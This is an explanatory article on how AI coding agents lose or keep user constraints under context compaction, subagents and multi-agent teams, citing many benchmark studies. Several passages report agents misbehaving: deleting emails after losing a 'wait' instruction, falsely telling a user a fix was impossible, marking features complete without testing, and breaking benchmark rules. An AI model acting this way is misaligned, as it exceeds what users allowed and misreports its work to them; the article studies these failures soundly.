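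| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

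The headline figure, 17%, is the unweighted average of these 24 numbers. Six of them are at or near zero, largely because a method that keeps only the last five turns must discard the first message. Without the two methods that write no summary, the average is 23%. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model, averages 50% on longer histories of 220,000 tokens. The 17% figure therefore describes a particular set of mostly small open models and is weak evidence of what a strong model would keep in a given session.

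Summaries kept the constraint more often when it appeared later in the history. With gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt and the tool sessions, it survived 36% of the time in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the latest message. The instruction to summarise comes at the end, so a late constraint is close to it. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised survival to 59% for the first message but barely changed it for the latest (81%), which is consistent with distance causing the loss. A specification normally comes at the start of a session, where the constraint was lost most often.

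### What the model did with the rule

The same study tested whether a model obeyed the constraint afterwards. After each history, gpt-oss-120b chose between two responses, only one of which complied, so guessing would score about 50%. With the full history and no constraint, it chose the compliant response 46% to 51% of the time. When the first message of the full history included the constraint, the rate rose to only 59% to 71%. With a summary followed by the constraint, it was between 93% and nearly 100%.

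For this model, a summary with the rule attached worked far better than the complete history, which also contained the rule. This is the best evidence here that compaction can improve compliance, and it fits the experiments in which models obeyed a newly stated constraint even late in a conversation. But the benefit depends on adding the rule back. With the summary alone, compliance in the 100,000-token tests was 48% to 61%, close to the rate when the model had never seen the rule.

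### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues therefore used a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, instead of the summariser to keep track of constraints. It checks each user message as it arrives for instructions meant to last. The software adds a one-sentence version of each instruction to a list and appends the list to the summary after each compaction. The list captured 90–95% of the constraints, and compliance rose to 93–96%. Checking all the user's messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds.

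Adding a sentence to Anthropic's prompt to ask for every lasting constraint helped much less. On the joined chats, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. A summariser has to find the rule among 100,000 tokens while also recording the state of the work, whereas the extractor only looks for constraints, one message at a time.

The extractor might still fail on the shop program. Its prompt excludes instructions that belong only to the current task, and the test is whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later. "Money is a whole number of cents" could fail that test, since it matters only for the shop. The extractor also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss rules in a file that the agent opened. The procedure as described only adds to the list, so a rule that the user later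 withdraws could stay there, and models given an outdated list usually follow it. The retention score counts missed constraints but not invented ones.

### Scores that hardly move

Salle and colleagues tested whether the information lost in summaries makes agents that compact often do worse on tasks that take hours. They ran four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in the OpenCode harness on parts of three benchmarks. The agent has to write the code behind a machine-learning paper in PaperBench, build a working copy of an existing program in ProgramBench, and improve a small language model by training it on a single graphics processor in PostTrainBench.

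They then varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and 2.0 times at the highest, while Opus 4.6 went from about five times to 0.7. Both models have windows of about a million tokens, and neither model's score changed measurably with the trigger. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards, but its ProgramBench score stayed flat. Gemini rarely compacted, so we can learn little from its results.

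The flat scores are limited evidence because the tests used three papers, two programs and two runs per setting. The error bars on PostTrainBench were too wide to support a conclusion. For the two models with large windows, even the highest trigger was only 38% of the window, so the test did not cover compaction near the limit. The comparison also left out runs that produced no valid submission. Still, fifteen compactions did GPT-5.4 no visible harm on PaperBench, a better result than the retention figures alone would suggest.

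A likely reason is that the agent's work was on disk. After a compaction, it could open its own files and see what it had built and what was missing. The task also stayed the same throughout, with no user adding new instructions. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The shop program would be fairly compaction-friendly too, since the 26 finished modules show where module 27 should begin, and most of them show how to store a price.

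### Variants, and what they cost

Harnesses can also shorten the history in other ways. The simplest is to delete old tool results, such as the output of commands and searches, by rule and without a summary. *Context editing* describes this feature in Anthropic's API, along with one that clears old reasoning. Another variant saves the full history to a file and mentions the file in the summary, so that the agent can look things up. Having a smaller model write the summary costs less. Subagents and recursive language models, which explore a long input through code, avoid the summary by splitting the text among several contexts.

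Salle and colleagues compared four of these variants with ordinary summaries at the 160,000-token trigger. None did reliably better on any benchmark. On PaperBench, some did much worse, depending on the model:

| Variant | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool output cleared as well | about the same | about the same | about the same |
| Full history saved to a file | about the same | about the same | 0.38 to 0.24 |
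| Older reasoning removed before summarising | no drop | 0.59 to 0.43 | no drop |
| Summary written by Claude Haiku 4.5 | about the same | 0.59 to 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.18 |

The file made compaction lossless in principle, but it didn't help any of the models and may have hurt GPT-5.3-Codex. An agent will search for missing information only if its context shows that something is missing. A cheap summariser that causes no loss on Opus 4.6 may still cause one on GPT-5.4.

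### A plan that existed only in the reasoning

Without the older reasoning, GPT-5.4's summariser had a record of what the agent had done but not why. Salle and colleagues did not trace what was lost, but Woolford and Suzuki examined one such loss in detail in a session they found by chance.

A user asked an agent running the open model Qwen3.8-27B in Pi to fix Pi's copying, which added stray line breaks and spaces to the text. In its reasoning, the agent worked out that an extension could intercept Pi's own copy function, and decided to build one. The history was compacted before the agent had written any of the extension. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the copying could not be intercepted.

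Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before the compaction and reran it from there. With compaction switched off, the agent built what it had planned in all 15 runs. After Pi's default summary, it did so in 13 of 35. Pi doesn't show the model's reasoning to the summariser, and 26 of the 35 summaries contained the unqualified claim that an interception was impossible. Some agents then treated this claim as if they had confirmed it themselves.

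The third method, Woolford and Suzuki's own, keeps word for word the user's messages and everything the agent wrote outside its reasoning, reduces each tool call to a short label, and lets the agent search the full history. It uses no summariser. The plan survived in 24 of 35 runs. When the search could not return reasoning, the plan survived in 40 of 70, so much of the benefit came from the visible text. A remark such as "let me check how the extension is wired to the interface" was enough to return many agents to the plan.

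The pattern held for GPT-6.1 Terra, a hosted OpenAI model, which kept to the plan in none of 20 runs after the default summary and in 14 of 20 with the version that could not recover reasoning. The test covered a single session, and the winning method was the testers' own, though they registered their predictions in advance and had judges score the results without knowing the method. A workaround is also not always a worse design than the original plan. Still, the outcome suggests an easy precaution for the shop program. If the agent works out the list of 40 modules in its reasoning, it should also write the list in a message or, better, a file.

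### Three rules and thirty summaries

With ProgramBench, a tester can track how rules disappear over many compactions. Its prompt tells the agent not to copy the reference program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. These three rules appear only in the first message, which OpenCode replaces with a summary. The summariser has explicit instructions to include constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check each summary for the three rules.

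On average, 0.92 of the rules were missing from the first summary. A simple model of what should happen next gives each surviving rule the same chance of being lost at every compaction, $0.92/3$, or about 31%. After $n$ compactions the expected number of missing rules would be

$$3\left(1-0.69^{\,n}\right).$$

| Summary | Rules missing, observed | Rules missing, constant loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
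| 10th | 1.93 | 2.9 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 3.0 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 3.0 |

The rules disappeared much more slowly than that. Going from 0.92 to 1.93 missing over nine further compactions means losing only about 7% of the surviving rules each time. A rule that reaches the first summary tends to stay, perhaps because the summary is short and the model attends to it closely when writing the next one.

But the averages mix very different models. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51. Opus 4.6 never dropped all three at once. At the lowest trigger, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 28 compactions a run and Opus 4.6 about five, so the late summaries must come mostly from the GPT models. The 30th summary's figure of 2.65 is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's average. Part of the rise may therefore reflect which runs were still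 going. Mixing models that keep nearly all the rules with models that keep almost none would also make the surviving rules look durable.

Rules missing from the summary did not clearly lead to more cheating. Salle and colleagues checked what happened between each summary and the next in runs where the agent had not broken a rule before the first compaction. The agent broke a rule that the summary had dropped in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%), and one that the summary had kept in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). That difference could easily be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs where the agent broke a rule, it did so before any compaction.

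The inbox experiment found a far larger effect, probably because its task gave the agent a reason to break the lost rule. Once the instruction to wait had gone, deleting emails was the obvious way to continue cleaning the inbox. An agent rewriting a file manager can go for hours without any reason to use the internet, even if its summary omits the ban on doing so.

### Seventeen percent and eighty-one percent

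In the same study, Salle and colleagues also examined 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary lost 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge from another company's model family.

This is far from 17%. Several differences between the studies contribute to the gap, including the kind of constraint. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, such as a button the user wanted, and summaries lost only 6% of those. Wang and colleagues excluded such requirements by definition. But without them, about 74% of the SWE-chat constraints were still preserved, so this difference accounts for only a small part of the gap.

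The summariser matters more. The SWE-chat sessions ran in Claude Code, while most of the 17% comes from small open models and methods that write no summary. With Pi's prompt, the one commercial model that Wang and colleagues tested had 88% retention on the tool sessions and 98% on the research sessions, at least as high as the figure for real sessions. Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the ProgramBench rules.

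Filler text explains much of the rest. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept only 6.7% of the constraints in the joined chats, where the constraint was one sentence in front of scores of unrelated conversations. A summariser could reasonably mistake "use metric units" for part of an old chat that no longer mattered. In a real session, the user's rules concern the work being summarised. The SWE-chat judge was also more lenient, since it accepted constraints that the summary clearly implied, while the other judge counted only stated ones.

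Weak summarisers still do badly on realistic text, though. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written into reports on GitHub, the code-sharing site, together with the agent sessions that dealt with those reports. They tried six methods, four using open models to summarise and the two without a summary, and none kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Neither study includes a model as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. The gap between 17% and 81% gives reason to expect better summaries from them, but GPT-5.3-Codex's record on ProgramBench suggests that strong coding models can be poor at this.

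### What to build, how to work, what not to touch

Among the SWE-chat constraints, summaries dropped 6.2% of the feature requirements, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change. With the second judge, the order of the last two was reversed, but both rates were still far above the average.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An unfinished feature is the next step, so it belongs in the summary. A ban on touching the checkout module is easier to leave out, because the agent can carry on without knowing about it, and nothing looks wrong until the agent edits the module.

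The files on disk make the difference worse because the agent can recover some omitted constraints from them but not others. If the summary omits that the shop must store times in UTC, the agent can still see the convention when it opens a finished module. But an untouched file looks the same whether the user protected it or nobody has got round to it yet, and the request to pause for review leaves no mark in the code either. This fits the earlier suggestion that obeying a prohibition leaves no examples to copy. However, the 6% and 36% measure only what was in the summaries, so recovery from files cannot explain why the summaries differed.

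Most of the six constraints on the shop program are visible in good code, though the ban on anything outside the standard library is less visible. Compaction is most likely to lose instructions that a user adds during the work, for example "don't change the discount rules, the accountant has approved them". These belong in a file that the harness reloads after every compaction, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md.

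### Training for life after a summary

Several groups in 2026 used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to try to improve models' compaction. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model jointly on its summaries and its task work. With this training, GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports for coding agents. That was 6.6 percentage points more than the same model solved using compaction without this training. The developers of GLM-5.2 used the method to train it.

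Task success is a faint signal for a summary that the model wrote a hundred steps earlier. RECAP, by Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, adds a more direct one. A good summary, on their account, leaves the agent behaving as it would have with the full history. Let $h$ be the full history, $\tilde h$ the compacted one, and $s$ whatever the agent has produced since the compaction. At each token that the agent writes afterwards, training measures how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities are:

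$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde h, s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h, s)\big).$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree exactly. Training penalizes the summary by the sum of this divergence over the tokens up to the next compaction, and also pushes the agent's later actions towards those it would have chosen with the full history.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a working context of 32,000 tokens and compared versions with and without each of these signals. BrowseComp-Plus is a test of web research.

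| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| With the penalty on the summary | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| With the push on later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| With both (RECAP) | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Task success only, 128,000-token window, no compaction | 63.8% | 55.5% |

RECAP recovered most of the performance lost to compaction on the research questions and about half on the bug reports. Scores varied by up to 3.9 points across the four repeats of the evaluation, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The penalty on the summary did little by itself, and much of the gain seems to depend on teaching the agent how to act after a summary. The method keeps the task instructions word for word through every compaction, so it can't lose rules stated in them. Nobody measured whether it keeps rules that arrive later.

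### Checking the summary before using it

A summary normally replaces the history at once, so no one can compare what the agent does next with what it would have done with the full history. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent keep working from the full history while the summariser runs. The agent takes about two to four more steps in that time. A judge model then checks that the summary supports the plan behind those steps and contains the facts they relied on. If it doesn't, the software repairs the summary before it replaces the history.

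With Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, accuracy rose by 1.3 to 8.8 points compared with ordinary compaction, and jobs finished 11% to 40% faster because the agent did not have to wait. Running the two in parallel without the judge saved time but did not improve accuracy. The judge rejected 1% to 8.5% of summaries, depending on the task, and a smaller judge worked nearly as well. Both models are modest, and on the coding tasks the software compacted after 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far earlier than the harnesses described above.

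About 90% of the failures that Chen and colleagues found in ordinary compaction were omissions. In one, the agent had three candidate names to check, and the summary left out the correct one. On the web tasks, 97% of the errors appeared in the agent's first step after the summary, and on the coding tasks, 88% appeared within three steps.

That speed is partly due to which errors the method can detect. The judge compares the summary with what the agent needs in its next few steps. If the agent is writing module 12 when the compaction starts, those steps may well involve prices, and the judge could notice that the summary omits the rule about cents. But they will not involve a special instruction for module 33 or a file the agent had no plans to open, so a summary that omits those would pass.

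## Dividing the work among several agents or fresh sessions

Compaction shortens a history after it has grown too long, while splitting the job keeps each context short from the start. If a worker starts with the 800-token shop specification and writes one 400-token module, the specification still makes up two thirds of its context at the end. In a single pass, it makes up 4.8% by the end of module 40. The drawback of splitting is that each worker has only the information it is given.

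There are four common ways to split the work, and they differ mainly in what the writer of module 40 can see.

| Arrangement | Where the six constraints are | What the writer sees of modules 1 to 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, then write in order | In the original request, word for word | All of them |
| Fresh sessions with a progress file | In a file, if the session opens it | The files it opens and the last session's notes |
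| Coordinator with parallel subagents | In the coordinator's brief, if the coordinator included them | Often nothing, because other subagents are still writing them |
| Recursive language model | In the text that the code passes to each call | Only what the code passes |

### One plan and forty calls

Bai and colleagues used the AgentWrite pipeline to produce LongWriter's training examples. One model call turns the user's request into a plan, in which each line gives one paragraph's main point and a length of 200 to 1,000 words. The software then calls the model once per line. Each call contains the original request, the whole plan, everything written so far, and the line for the next paragraph.

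For the shop program, the model could no longer stop at module 31, because the software controls when the job ends. The model could still leave a module out of the plan, but a script can check that the plan has 40 lines before any writing starts.

With AgentWrite, GPT-4o's longest outputs grew from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. Bai and colleagues tested it on 120 writing requests with stated lengths. On requests for 4,000 words or more, GPT-4o alone scored 5.6 out of 100 for length, on a scale where a text a third as long as requested scores zero. AgentWrite raised the length score to 86.8 and the quality score from 85.3 to 87.5. GPT-4o assigned the quality scores, so it was grading its own writing. The AgentWrite texts sometimes repeated earlier paragraphs or included summaries partway through.

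In another version, the model wrote all the paragraphs in parallel, so no call could see the others' text. On the longest requests, quality fell to 80.9, and coherence dropped most. Seeing earlier text therefore helps even in essays, whose paragraphs depend on each other much less than program modules do.

Each call includes the earlier text as input, so over 40 calls the earlier modules of the shop program would add up to 312,000 input tokens, for a program of 16,000 tokens. By module 40, the constraints are at least as far back in the context as in a single pass, so AgentWrite prevents early stopping but does nothing about dilution. The judge scored qualities such as relevance and clarity, so its scores would not reflect a broken constraint such as a price stored as `12.50`. A harness could address the dilution by repeating the six constraints after the text so far, next to the line for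 module 40.

### Sessions that start from files

A harness can leave the earlier text on disk and start each session with an empty context, instead of passing all of that text forward. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes such a design for jobs that last hours or days. According to AI Engineer, a conference for software developers, the first session turns the user's request into a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository and a start-up script. The feature list records whether each feature passes its tests. Anthropic kept the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it.

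In the shop program, one entry might look like this:

```json
{"module": 27, "name": "discounts", "passes": false}
```

A new session would read the list and the progress file, choose an unfinished module, write and test it, update the files and end. An online summary of Anthropic's post, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists the failures that led to the design. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. Later sessions saw the existing progress and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end. A list with nine entries still marked `false` makes it harder for a session to declare the shop finished at module 31.

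The list records what remains to be done but not how to do it. If the opening session rewrites the specification as 40 short entries, the rule about cents can disappear just as it can in a summary. The safest approach is to save the original specification in a file and have the harness load it into every session, which adds 800 tokens to each one.

The O'Reilly developer who indexed 18,000 chat records arrived at a similar design after a first attempt failed because Claude Haiku 4.5 lost track of its progress and the duplicates, both of which it had to keep in its context. The new instructions told the agent to update a progress file after every line and to expect to run out of context long before the end. Each new session also compared the progress file with the last line actually written. Through this check, one session found that an earlier one had written a note about records 238 to 296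 in place of 59 lines. If it had relied on the progress file alone, it would have carried on from the error.

For the last four fixes before a software release, the same developer wrote a brief with file paths, line numbers, exact changes and tests, then gave it to a fresh session. Another AI session had recommended starting fresh, on the grounds that an agent that already knows the code tends to skim new instructions and improvise. O'Reilly reports that the approach worked well, but there was no comparison with continuing the old session. The argument fits the experiments in which models followed recently stated constraints best.

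Starting fresh is not always worthwhile. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's next harness no longer needed resets, so it ran as one continuous session with compaction. It divided the work by role. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a builder wrote the program one feature at a time, and a reviewer tested it. The agents communicated through files.

Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent on one request for a program that lets people make retro video games. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. Characters in the single agent's program did not respond to the controls, while the game in the harness's version was playable. The harness differed from the single agent in its planner, feature-by-feature schedule and reviewer, so the comparison does not show which of them produced the improvement. The planner had also turned the request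 into 16 features, well beyond what the single agent attempted.

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the feature-by-feature schedule, and the model could still build coherently. Anthropic kept the planner, which supplied a full specification, because without it the builder produced a program with fewer features. The reviewer also still helped, but Anthropic used it only for a single check at the end.

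### A coordinator and its briefs

Parallel subagents save time as well as context. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search, saves the plan outside its context, and starts three to five subagents that search at the same time. Each subagent reads many pages in its own context and returns only its findings. On an internal test of research questions, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which can be divided by company.

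The team also used far more tokens. By Anthropic's count, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times the single agent's use. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Some of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens.

At first, the lead agent gave subagents instructions that were too short, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

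In the shop program, a short brief could also omit a rule. Suppose a coordinator divides the 40 modules among eight subagents and writes each brief itself, including each of the six constraints 95% of the time. Of the 48 constraints it should include across the briefs, it omits 2.4 on average, and if the omissions are independent, only 9% of runs have eight complete briefs. Each omission affects five modules, and the subagent that writes them has no way to detect it. Copying the whole specification into all eight briefs would take 6,400 tokens, less than half the length of the program. The 95% is an assumption, but copying would still be better at any rate below 100%.

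A coordinator may also withhold information deliberately. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), a system for open-ended discovery, agents try many approaches to improve a score. The coordinator sees summaries of every attempt, but an agent exploring a new direction sees only the files it starts from, so that it doesn't repeat small refinements of an approach others have already tried. This makes sense when agents should try different approaches, but the shop's 40 modules have to be consistent with each other.

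### Calls made by code

In principle, a recursive language model prevents the coordinator from paraphrasing. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the user's whole prompt as a variable in a running Python program. The model initially sees only some facts about the variable, such as its length and opening words. It writes code that can inspect parts of the prompt and call the model again on any piece of text. After each step, the model sees only a short excerpt of the code's printed output. The loop ends when the code puts the answer in a variable named `Final`.

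For the shop program, the model might write something like this, where `rules` holds the six constraints and `modules` the 40 descriptions:

```python
program = []
for m in modules:
    program.append(ask_model(rules + "\nWrite this module: " + m))
Final = "\n".join(program)
```

The loop passes the same rules to all 40 calls and skips no module unless the list is wrong. The finished program can also be longer than the model's output limit, because the code assembles it. But the model has to choose to write the loop this way. It could instead write a shortened version of the rules into the code, and all 40 calls would then get the same mistake. The calls also can't see each other's modules.

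Zhang and colleagues instead tested questions about long inputs. The four tasks were answering questions about a code repository (CodeQA), answering questions that require facts from several of 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), labelling and counting the entries of a long list (OOLONG), and a version of OOLONG about pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs). The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100 and, where reported, the average cost per question.

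| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of input, tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Whole input in the context | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compacting agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

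The recursive model beat the compacting agent on every task, but the comparison favours it. To save money, the compacting agent used the much smaller GPT-5-nano for its summaries, while the recursive model made its extra calls to the larger GPT-5-mini. A cheap summariser can sharply lower the scores of some models. On the last two tasks, the input fits within GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, so the agent had little need to compact it, and its scores hardly differ from those of GPT-5 alone.

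OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than the recursive model on the first two tasks once the input was in a file. When the task is to find a few facts in a very long text, most of the gain seems to come from keeping the text out of the context, and little from the extra calls. The pairs task has an input of 32,000 tokens, which is short for GPT-5, but the question requires comparing nearly every pair of entries. The recursive model scored 58.0 on this task, while the others scored below 5. Dividing the work helped there because the task consisted of a very large number of small checks, like the 240 checks of the shop program.

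A bad division can also make results worse. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. With hints on how to split the problems, both scores recovered to slightly above those of the model alone. The weaker Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, which spread to the calls below when there were deeper levels of calls.

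### Choices that no rule covers

The shop could still fail even if every worker received all six constraints and followed them perfectly. The specification requires errors to go through `report_error` but doesn't define what a function does afterwards. `issue_refund` might return `False` when a refund fails, while the module that calls it checks only for an exception. Both modules follow the rules and pass their own tests, but a customer whose refund failed gets an email saying it went through.

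The best-known argument against splitting programming work among agents is based on this problem. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025), a co-founder of Cognition, which makes Devin, argues that agents should share context and that actions carry implicit decisions. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone, in which information gets lost along the way. In its example, a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird, one agent draws the scenery and another draws the bird, and nothing makes the two match.

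Running all the workers on the same model helps, because they will make many of the same choices. If each of eight workers picks the most common convention 90% of the time, all eight pick it in 43% of programs. But a program of 40 modules involves many such choices, and one disagreement can break it. The coordinator can settle the important ones in advance by writing down the name, arguments and return value of every function that other modules use. This makes the brief longer, and someone has to know beforehand which choices will matter.

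*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures in coding, mathematics and general tasks into 14 types, in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. The types include disobeying the task specification, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. The models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old. The catalogue also can't show whether a single agent would have avoided the same failures.

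Separate contexts change which failures are possible. Cemri and colleagues studied systems in which the agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, and compares the failures in the two settings. With private contexts, losing the conversation history and repeating steps are no longer on the list of failures. Disobeying the specification, in a form called "scope distortion", and failing to ask for clarification both become more acute. This is similar to the tradeoff in the shop program, where a fresh worker has no long history to lose track of but depends entirely on its brief.

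*E2Edev* (2025), a benchmark for building software from a list of requirements, found that ChatDev, a framework that organises agents like the staff of a software company, loses requirements between agents. One agent analyses the requirements, but the agent that writes the code receives only high-level guidance from the "Executive Officer" and never sees the detailed requirements. Multi-agent frameworks misread requirements less often overall, but they had more trouble with details. MetaGPT, another multi-agent framework, passed only about half of a set of small programming exercises with GPT-4o, and nearly 30% of its outputs did not use the required function name, which a single model would have seen in its prompt.

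In April, Yan (2026) revised the argument in *Multi-Agents*. Systems in which many agents write at once still see little use, but Cognition now has several agents contribute analysis while a single agent does all the writing. According to gu-log's *multi-agent*, a digest of articles on the subject, one of these agents reviews Devin's code in a clean context and finds about two bugs per set of changes, around 58% of them severe. These figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Cognition sells Devin, but its revised advice agrees with Anthropic's experience, in which a separate reviewer remained useful after dividing the building work had stopped helping. Anthropic's post on its research system also describes most coding as a poor fit for teams of agents, because fewer of its parts can run in parallel.

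### Teams on an equal budget

Anthropic's team of research agents outperformed a single agent while using several times as many tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, removed much of that advantage by giving teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and maximum number of steps. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested 260 configurations, with up to nine models on six benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

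They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent workers never communicate, and the software joins their outputs without checking them. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns the work and reviews it. Members of a decentralized team discuss the task, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and some direct discussion. The table shows the percentage difference between the single agent's average score and those of the worst and best kinds of team, relative to the single agent's score.

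| Benchmark | Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | −35% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | −11% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on the command line | −19% | +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | −70% | −39.1% |

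On the financial questions, a centralized team scored 63.1% on average, compared with 34.9% for a single agent. The team's agents could research different aspects of a company at once, while the single agent searched one source after another and covered too little. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

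Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. But on Workbench, a decentralized team did better than a single agent that already scored 62.9%. The researchers' statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. If the rule holds, teams will stop helping on any given job once models become good enough at it. Similarly, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 no longer needed its work split into features.

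Checking the workers' output helped. By one measure, based on the record of each run, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures are high because they estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. Measured by unsolved tasks, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent.

The shop program is more like the bug-fixing benchmark than the financial one, because its modules call each other. On the bug-fixing benchmark, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent, but the differences are small and each model attempted only 20 tasks in each arrangement. The benchmarks show when dividing the work helps to finish a task, but none of them measures how well agents follow a list of standing rules. It is therefore still unclear whether a worker with a short context follows the rule about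 cents more reliably.

### Subagents against a cleared history

A developer choosing between compaction and subagents would want to see both tested with the same model, harness and tasks. Salle and colleagues left subagents out of their comparison of compaction methods and named them as future work. They also point out that earlier comparisons, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, gave the agent its long input at the start. In a programming session, most of the text comes from the agent's own work.

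The closest test is in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its "agent swarm" is a coordinator that can start up to 100 subagents, according to Kimi's announcement. On BrowseComp, the model scored 60.6% as a single agent with no context management and 74.9% with "Discard-all", which deletes the accumulated history when the context overflows. The swarm scored 78.4%.

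Moonshot emphasises the swarm's gain of 17.8 points over the plain single agent, but discarding the history produced 14.3 of those points, and the swarm added only 3.5 more. Moonshot had also trained the model to create and direct subagents, an advantage most harnesses lack. The discarding method writes no summary, so the test doesn't show how subagents compare with ordinary compaction. It does show that discarding a full context can give a single agent most of the gain that a team would.

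The swarm was also faster. On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts from the web, it reached a given accuracy in between a third and a 4.5th of the single agent's time, and its final score was 79.0% compared with 72.7%. On Moonshot's own benchmark, the swarm scored 58.3% and the single agent 41.6%. One of that benchmark's four categories is writing texts of more than 100,000 words, the closest any of these comparisons comes to long-form output. Moonshot gives no separate score for that category, and it designed the benchmark's tasks to reward parallel work.

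### What a 27-hour task tests

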